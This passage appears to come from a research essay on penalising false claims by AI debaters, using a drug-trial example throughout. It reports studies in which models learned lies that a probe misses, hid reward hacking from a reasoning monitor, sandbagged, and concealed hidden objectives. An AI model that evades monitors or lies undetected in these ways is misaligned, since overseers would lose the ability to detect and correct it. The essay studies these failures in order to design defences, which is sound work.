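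Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for a probe that would work on every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 71 per cent of the differences in the probes' performance. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797.

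The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. Their tests on artificial examples suggest that someone who knows what kind of deception to expect could get much of the gain without seeing the results first. The organiser of a debate knows more about this than most users of lie detectors, since a debater's lies are mostly false statements about evidence, and could train a probe on those. But a debater under pressure to win might switch to a kind of deception the organiser had not expected.

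A detector can also respond to a statement's wording instead of the belief behind it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied models that said, truthfully or falsely, that they did not know an answer. They built one detector by comparing a model's activations when it played characters who hide their knowledge with those when it played honest characters. On Llama 3.3, the detector flagged 88 per cent of the false denials but also 95 per cent of the true ones, because it had learned to recognise a denial of knowledge.

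This matters for the drug trial because "I found no liver failure" is the same sentence whether or not A saw the entry. To remove the effect of wording, the researchers built another detector from two sets of questions, one that the model could answer and one that nobody could. They put the same scripted denial after every question, so only the questions and the model's knowledge differed. On Llama replies with identical wording, this detector had an AUROC of 0.793, while nearly all detectors based on random directions in the activations scored 0.733 or lower. It also beat the random detectors on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

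That is evidence that activations can contain information about a model's knowledge that its words do not, but it is weak because the true and false denials answered different questions, so the detector may have responded partly to the topic. The researchers also entered a combined version in their own replay of a public lie-detection competition, where it would have come 16th of 30. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

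### How far to trust a flag

Suppose debaters make 1,000 false claims, of which 100 are lies and 900 are sincere mistakes. A detector that catches 73 per cent of lies, like the corrected Apollo probe, and flags 1 per cent of sincere mistakes will flag 73 lies and 9 mistakes, so 89 per cent of its flags will be correct. That share falls as lies become rarer, and if lies were rare enough, most of the same detector's flags would be false alarms.

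If 100 of 1,000 false claims are lies and the other 900 are mistakes, a detector that catches 50 per cent of lies and flags 20 per cent of mistakes will flag 50 lies and 180 mistakes. Only 22 per cent of the claims it flags will be lies. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, the same as the follow-up probe's on trained liars. A rule that relied on it would punish more than three sincere debaters for every liar.

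In general, if a share π of false claims are lies, and the detector flags a share s of lies and a share f of mistakes, the proportion of its flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If only 10 of the 1,000 false claims are lies, the share of flagged claims that are lies falls to 42 per cent for the better detector and 2 per cent for the worse one. If 500 are lies, the share is 71 per cent even for the worse detector. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a lie when debaters are more honest, so a developer that trains debaters to lie less should trust the same detector's flags less afterwards.

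Setting a stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more lies. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each test dataset. None of their six detectors caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any of the four models. With the original mix of 100 lies and 900 mistakes, 84 per cent of the best detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss 53 lies.

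These calculations are optimistic about false alarms. Researchers usually measure them on honest answers that are also true, but a debate organiser needs the rate for sincere claims that are false. A debater arguing hard for a doubtful claim might look more like a liar than a model answering an ordinary request does. Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that standard probes flag harmless fiction and role-play, and defending an assigned side is somewhat like both. An organiser would need to measure false alarms on sincere mistakes from real debates before penalising any debater because of a flag.

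### When the detector affects the reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector's flags influence training. They built 65,000 examples in which a model has background information and a user asks about it. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has a truthful answer and one that contradicts the background information.

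The researchers correctly labelled 5 per cent of the examples and trained an activation probe on them. Simulated reviewers then compared the answers in the rest, preferring a lie to the truth unless the probe flagged it. An undetected lie therefore earned 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards resemble those in a debate where a convincing falsehood wins more votes than the truth. Cundy and Gleave point out that simply showing reviewers an alarm when the probe suspects a lie creates the same incentives. Showing such an alarm to a debate judge would create them too.

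If the probe caught every lie with the same probability s, as the earlier payoff model assumed, the average reward for lying would be

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s.

The average reward for lying is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever s is above one third. A probe that caught 70 per cent of lies should have made lying much worse than telling the truth, with an average reward of −0.1.

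When the researchers trained the model with GRPO and the probe caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, the model learned to deceive in more than 85 per cent of its answers. With a probe that caught 57 per cent of lies, 93 per cent of the final model's answers in one sample were lies, compared with 8 per cent with a probe that caught 95 per cent.

The calculation failed because 70 per cent was an average over the lies in the original data, and the model could learn to tell lies that the probe catches less often. Suppose the probe always catches seven of every ten lies and always misses the other three because of how they are phrased. A lie chosen at random earns −0.1 on average, but one of those three earns 2 every time. GRPO has the model try different answers and reinforces whichever earn the most, so training makes the model tell more of the lies that the probe misses. The trained models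 did evade the probe almost every time.

A larger penalty would not solve this problem, because a lie that the detector never flags earns 2 whatever the penalty is.

Results were very different with DPO, a method that learns from a fixed collection of paired answers. The model deceived in less than 25 per cent of its answers at realistic detection rates, and its deception rose gradually as the probe got worse. Under DPO a model never tries out its own answers during training, so it learns little about which lies escape detection. It mostly learns how often reviewers prefer lies in general.

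Keeping the trained model close to an honest one also helped. GRPO can penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, which here had learned to imitate the reviewers' preferred answers. With a probe that caught about 70 per cent of lies, strengthening this penalty pushed deception towards zero, but when it was weakened the model lied undetected about 90 per cent of the time. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90 per cent of lies.

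Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90 per cent, a training method that limits experimentation, a strong constraint to keep the model close to a trusted one, and a separate detector not used in training. Developers could not meet the first recommendation if debaters resemble the 13 trained liars. The second conflicts with debate, which relies on debaters trying arguments against each other and learning which ones survive. A developer could follow it by applying DPO to stored debates, but the debaters would get less practice at finding flaws.

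A 90 per cent detection rate may not always be enough. GRPO used a reward model, a second network that had learned to predict the reviewers' preferences. When few lies escaped the probe, the reward model's training data apparently contained too few of them for it to learn to score them higher. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. If a debate applied the detector's flag directly to each claim, a debater that happened to tell an undetected lie would get the full reward at once, so safety would probably require a higher detection rate.

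The experiment was small, with one dataset and models of up to eight billion parameters. The lies were also unusually easy to define, because each contradicted information in the prompt. The probe read the original model's activations as that model processed the answers, so a trained model could evade the probe only by changing its words. If the probe had read the trained model's activations, training could also have changed those, and the results might have been better or worse.

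### A penalty on written reasoning

The reasoning judge was the most accurate detector in the tests on trained liars, but it may also be the easiest to make unreliable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. This worked far better than looking only at the stronger model's actions and final answers. But as Cundy and Gleave describe, when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model changed its reasoning to avoid setting off the monitor.

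Google ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

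During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. By the end, a judge reading the reasoning would have missed 36.4 per cent of the hacks, up from 11.2 per cent, because the reasoning did not mention them.

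In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The run was small, did not contribute to any production model, and involved shortcuts, not lies to a judge. Still, a debate that penalised A whenever its reasoning mentioned the hidden liver failure would apply the same kind of pressure. A could avoid the penalty by leaving the patient out of its reasoning while continuing to deny the case.

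Keeping a model close to its original version may not keep its written reasoning honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 attempt to reproduce earlier experiments with open models, used the same kind of penalty for moving away from a reference model. The trained models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. The penalty that reduced lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiment could therefore make a reasoning judge less useful.

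Some models may be able to hide their thinking even without such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. An organiser who relies on a reasoning judge should therefore test each new debater for this ability.

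A lie detector is safer to use on finished debaters than as part of the reward. In the GRPO experiment, many of the lies the probe missed still had higher probe scores than truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. A developer could use such a check to decide whether to investigate a debater or stop using it. But if the developer kept retraining until a debater passed, the check would also select for debaters that evade it, though it would have far fewer chances to do so than a penalty applied at every training step.

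## Negligence and recklessness as standards for AI debaters

Penalising negligent or reckless claims depends less on lie detectors than penalising knowing falsehoods. A negligence rule needs no lie detector, and records of a debater's work can provide some of the evidence of recklessness.

### The negligent-falsehood standard

The standard that Evans and colleagues propose covers claims that an AI system could have recognised as too likely to be false. It refers to likelihood because evaluators often can't be certain which claims are false.

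To judge the liver-failure claim, evaluators would start with the information debater A had. The page from the appendix shows that the claim is false, but evaluators can hold that page against A only if A had the appendix or could easily have obtained it. If the developer should have supplied the appendix and didn't, the developer may be responsible instead.

The evaluators would then consider what AI systems of the time could have worked out from that information. A's own ability doesn't matter, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by using a weak system, or one that only seemed weak. The evaluators would also decide how much certainty the setting requires. A claim that is 60 per cent likely to be true may be acceptable as a guess in casual conversation but not as a flat statement to a drug regulator.

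A negligence standard is easier to enforce than an honesty rule because it ignores the system's motive. Under an honesty rule, a developer could try to avoid penalties by building a system whose beliefs nobody can interpret, deluding the system, or keeping the speaking model ignorant of what another model had found. None of these would help under a negligence rule. Evans and colleagues would still test for honesty as a supplement, because a mostly truthful system that is also honest is unlikely to have chosen its rare false statements for their harmful effects.

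### Who sets the standard, and how it changes

Someone has to decide what is probably false and which mistakes are excusable. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could take over that role and use it for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore let AI systems contradict the accepted view if the systems express suitable doubt and acknowledge the disagreement. They also want evaluators to publish their reasoning and revisit old rulings. In the drug trial, a manufacturer that ran the debate could make its own debater look careful by comparing it with models that read medical tables badly.

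The standard also rises as AI improves, so a mistake that is excusable in January could be negligent by December. Evans and colleagues favour this because better systems can avoid more errors and mislead people more skilfully. They would start with a standard that most useful systems can meet, except where falsehoods are so harmful that a weak system should not be used at all. In debate training, a moving standard would reward the same conduct differently at different times. An organiser could avoid this by fixing the standard for each training run.

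A harder problem arises when the debater understands a subject better than the evaluators do. If they penalise every claim they can't verify, they lose the benefit of its knowledge, but if they accept such claims, the debater can lie freely. Debate is meant to help, but the opponent can help only if it understands the subject too.

### Comparing the debater with other models

One way to establish negligence is to compare an AI system's claim with what similar systems would say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and says they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have said something more accurate or admitted that they didn't know.

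An organiser could apply this to the drug trial by giving several comparison models the same report, tools and time that A had, and asking them whether any treated patient had liver failure, without giving them a side to defend. Suppose the claim counts as negligent if at least 16 of 20 runs either report the case or decline to rule one out. Models that avoid the mistake only 60 per cent of the time would still reach 16 in about 5 per cent of tests. The runs are repeated because a single one can be unrepresentative. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven medical AI systems on 32 difficult cases, found that the same system sometimes answered the same case differently on different dates.

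The comparison models may also make the same mistakes as A. In *ClinEdge*, all seven systems failed the same 11 cases, often by choosing the same wrong treatment. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. The test doesn't show whether the cause was similar training or ambiguous passages.

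Models sometimes make the same mistake because they share a habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the reference answer was per gram. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so using better comparison models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes.

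The standard is supposed to excuse a mistake that no AI system could have avoided. But if every system skips the same easy check, they may all be careless, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Evans and colleagues expect this problem where systems have similar incentives. Models trained to win debates would be poor benchmarks for one another, because they may all have learned to overlook inconvenient evidence.

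A can also be compared with its opponent, debater B, which is often a copy of the same model. B found the appendix entry, which shows that a system with A's abilities could find it. This doesn't prove that A was careless, because B knew which claim to attack and could search for a single exception.

If no similar system exists, Evans and colleagues suggest building a benchmark from AI systems that only rate the accuracy of statements. The evaluators and the benchmark each score a statement from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators give the liver-failure claim 0.02 after seeing the appendix. A was negligent if the benchmark systems, working from A's information, give the claim 0.15, but not if they give it 0.8.

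The benchmark systems don't need to be able to argue A's case, but someone has to decide how capable they should be. For a claim stated as a probability, A is also excused if its figure lies between the benchmark's and the evaluators', because A has then done better than the benchmark.

### What the debater checked and how sure it claimed to be

The organiser could use a record of A's work to detect carelessness that the comparison models share. For example, the organiser could list the checks available for each type of claim and log which ones the debater ran. For a claim that a side effect never occurred, the list might include opening every safety appendix and searching for synonyms. A debater that searched for "liver failure" but not "hepatic failure" would have skipped an obvious check. The list should include a check only if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the burden of running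 it.

But if the rule rewarded opening files, training could produce a debater that opened every appendix and used none of them. The organiser would need to test whether debaters that run the listed checks make fewer false claims, and remove any check that makes no difference.

Past accuracy provides a further test. A debater is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time. Evans and colleagues point out that a debater could give 90 per cent confidence to nine obvious truths and one clear falsehood and still look perfectly calibrated. Comparing only similar claims, such as denials of side effects, would make this harder. Even then, calibration is evidence about a debater's habits and can't establish fault for a single claim.

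### Questioning an earlier copy

A debater can also avoid blame by changing what its claim meant. For example, A might reply that a patient who had stopped taking the drug was not "treated". The judge needs to know what A meant by that word before A saw the evidence. Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues introduced for debates on physics problems, is one way to find out.

1. A says that no treated patient had liver failure.
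2. B chooses this claim and writes a question of up to 200 characters, such as "Does 'treated' include patients who stopped taking the drug early?"
3. A copy of A, as it was just after making the claim, answers in up to 200 characters. It knows nothing about how the debate has gone since.
4. B can repeat the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, with a language model, the organiser can create the copy by running the same model again without the relevant messages in its context.

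If the copy answers that "treated" includes those patients, A can no longer use the excuse. If it answers that the word excludes them, B can argue that a claim that leaves out patients who became too ill to continue is poor evidence of safety. If it refuses to answer, B can rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasive answers. Barnes and colleagues work through the same possibilities for their ambiguous iceberg argument. A dishonest debater must either commit to one meaning, which the opponent can attack, or risk contradicting itself.

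Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Barnes and colleagues found that it extends the problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. In later protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination lets the judge avoid reading everything the task holds in memory.

Contradictory answers are evidence of evasion but don't prove that A lied. Honest debaters use ambiguous words too, and language models can give different answers to the same question by chance. Suppose an honest debater gives a stray answer 5 per cent of the time. If B asks ten times, B has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one stray answer, and can show the judge that one and leave out the rest. Showing all ten answers would fix this. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues also raised the problem that a sufficiently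 obscure question could make honest copies disagree, which showing all the answers would not solve.

Consistent answers don't prove honesty either. If A had already read the entry and decided to deny it before making the claim, every copy from that point could give the same denial. Barnes and colleagues also warn that debaters would have an incentive to coordinate with their own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent's copies. They think the game may have no stable equilibrium, which could disrupt training.

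Evans and colleagues suggest more general questions, such as whether a day's independent research would significantly change the user's mind. These questions help with arguments that mislead by selecting accurate facts, because a debater that has left out something important must either admit it or answer falsely. Holland and colleagues showed that such arguments can survive a debate that reaches the right verdict.

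### Recklessness as confidence without checking

A debater that claims certainty without checking looks reckless, and the record contains both its stated confidence and the checks it made. Suppose denials of side effects have proved true 97 per cent of the time when debaters read all the safety appendices, but only 82 per cent when they read just the main text. A debater that read just the main text would overstate its confidence by 17 percentage points if it said it was 99 per cent sure, but not if it instead said that it had not opened the appendices.

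Whether this is enough depends on the definition of recklessness. The record can settle the question under the Eleventh Circuit's test, which is based on conduct. It may not settle it under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires awareness of the risk, because a large gap between how confident A was and how much it checked may only show that A is badly calibrated.

The record is better evidence of awareness if it contains a warning. A search tool might have reported that it could not read 40 pages, or A might have told an earlier questioner that it was only 75 per cent sure. The organiser could also create a warning by telling debaters the 82 per cent figure before they speak. But a model can have a warning in its context and still not take it into account. Awareness is clearest when a debater repeats its claim, with no further checks, after the opponent has pointed to specific contrary evidence.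 Judges draw the same inference about lawyers who keep defending a citation after it has been challenged.

### Chances to withdraw a claim

A debate could give A one turn to withdraw a challenged claim, much as Rule 11 gives lawyers 21 days. But withdrawal without penalty encourages bluffing. Suppose A gains 1 from a false claim unless B exposes it, which happens half the time, and A loses only that gain if it withdraws. A then gains 0.5 on average from making a claim it knows is false.

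If having a claim exposed as false lowers A's payoff by a total of 3, including the lost gain, the expected payoff from the lie falls to −0.5. A claim that A thinks is 75 per cent likely to be true still has an expected payoff of 0.625, so A has no reason to withhold it.

B could also challenge everything, hoping that A will withdraw true claims to be safe, so the rule should require B to cite specific evidence for each challenge. Whatever happens to the original claim, a debater should never make a second false claim to protect it. Evans and colleagues think developers might be able to meet this requirement even in the worst case, although not to prevent every mistake. Evaluators could test whether a debater meets it by automatically asking follow-up questions after each error.

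### Rewarding confession separately

Another approach is to reward a debater for admitting what it did, without reducing its reward for the debate. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the main answer.

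Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge about the length of its sentences by writing false word counts beside them. The same judge scored its confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the word limits.

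Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. They think honesty earns more reward because a true confession is easy to prove. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, confessing earns more as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. For example, debater A could support its confession by pointing to the entry it had read.

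The argument is weaker if A denies everything. A LessWrong comment on the method, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, objects that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original answer. A capable debater might learn which denials the judge cannot disprove. The word-count result is encouraging because the model had learned to deceive one judge but still confessed to the deception. But it had nothing to lose by confessing, and a debater with a hidden aim might have something to lose.

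Confessions are also incomplete. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, so the method is better at revealing knowing falsehoods than careless ones. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse. The confessions often included the wrong answers but not the motive, which was to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. An admission that the liver-failure claim was false would likewise not establish A's motive. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly when people ask the right questions, but not disclose what nobody thought to ask about.

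Other researchers train models to admit things when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them. When questioned about hidden objectives, the trained models scored 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of reports that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The original model lied and scored 0. But in a follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that the method makes models get more facts wrong, which is a serious drawback in a debater. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) extended the idea to AI agents, training them to report their own covert misbehaviour as they worked.

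A debate organiser can't use a confession to penalise the debater, because that would remove the reason to confess. The judge can't see the confession during training either, because the debater would lose votes for confessing. The organiser could still use confessions to check other tests of fault. If debaters often confessed to reading entries that the record suggested they had missed, the record would be a poor guide to fault.

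### A graduated scheme

These tests could be combined into a scheme with larger penalties for greater fault. No source proposes the scheme below, and its numbers are illustrative. As before, a false claim brings a gain of 1, and B exposes it half the time. The total loss includes losing that gain.

| What debater A did | Evidence | Finding | Total loss if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched properly and missed the entry | A ran the listed checks, and most comparison models missed the entry too | No fault | 1 |
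| Skimmed the appendix carelessly | A skipped obvious checks, and most comparison models found the entry | Negligence | 3 |
| Saw the appendix listed and did not open it | A claimed certainty despite a title that warned of contrary evidence | Recklessness | 5 |
| Read the entry and denied it | A's notes or reasoning mention the entry | Knowledge | 10 |

Withdrawing the claim would not reduce these losses, but repeating it after B had shown the page would raise them to the next level. A lie detector's flag could prompt a closer look at the record, but current detectors fail too often for a flag alone to show that the debater knew the claim was false.

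The scheme gives a sincere debater a reason to be careful. Suppose proper checks take 0.2 off the debater's reward and reduce the chance that a claim is false from 25 to 5 per cent. A careful debater's expected reward is then 0.775, compared with 0.625 for a negligent one.

The losses should also depend on how far a claim is from the truth. Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise sharply with severity, and suggest measuring severity as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where raising a puts more weight on extreme falsehoods. If a is 1, ten statements with an accuracy of 0.9 score 1 in total, slightly more than the 0.95 for one blatant falsehood with an accuracy of 0.05. If a is 3, the ten small errors total 0.01 and the blatant falsehood scores 0.86. An organiser could multiply the loss for negligence, recklessness or knowledge by this score, but blatant falsehoods would then need slightly larger base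 losses to be deterred as strongly.

The scheme will often fail to prove that a debater knew its claim was false, because a debater that read the entry and lied may leave the same log as one that opened the page and overlooked the entry. The loss for negligence therefore has to be large enough to deter lying by itself. A loss of 3 gives a lie that looks like carelessness an expected payoff of −0.5, but a loss of 1.5 would raise that payoff to 0.25, and training would favour lies that leave no proof of knowledge.

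The scheme is weakest against lies about things that other models would miss. If A understands an obscure entry that the comparison models overlook, the scheme treats A's denial as an innocent mistake. A loses only 1 if B exposes the lie, so lying has an expected payoff of 0.5. The organiser could add copies of A that have no side to defend to the comparison, since they would have A's ability without its reason to lie. But if training had taught A to conceal such entries whenever it read a trial report, the copies might conceal them too.
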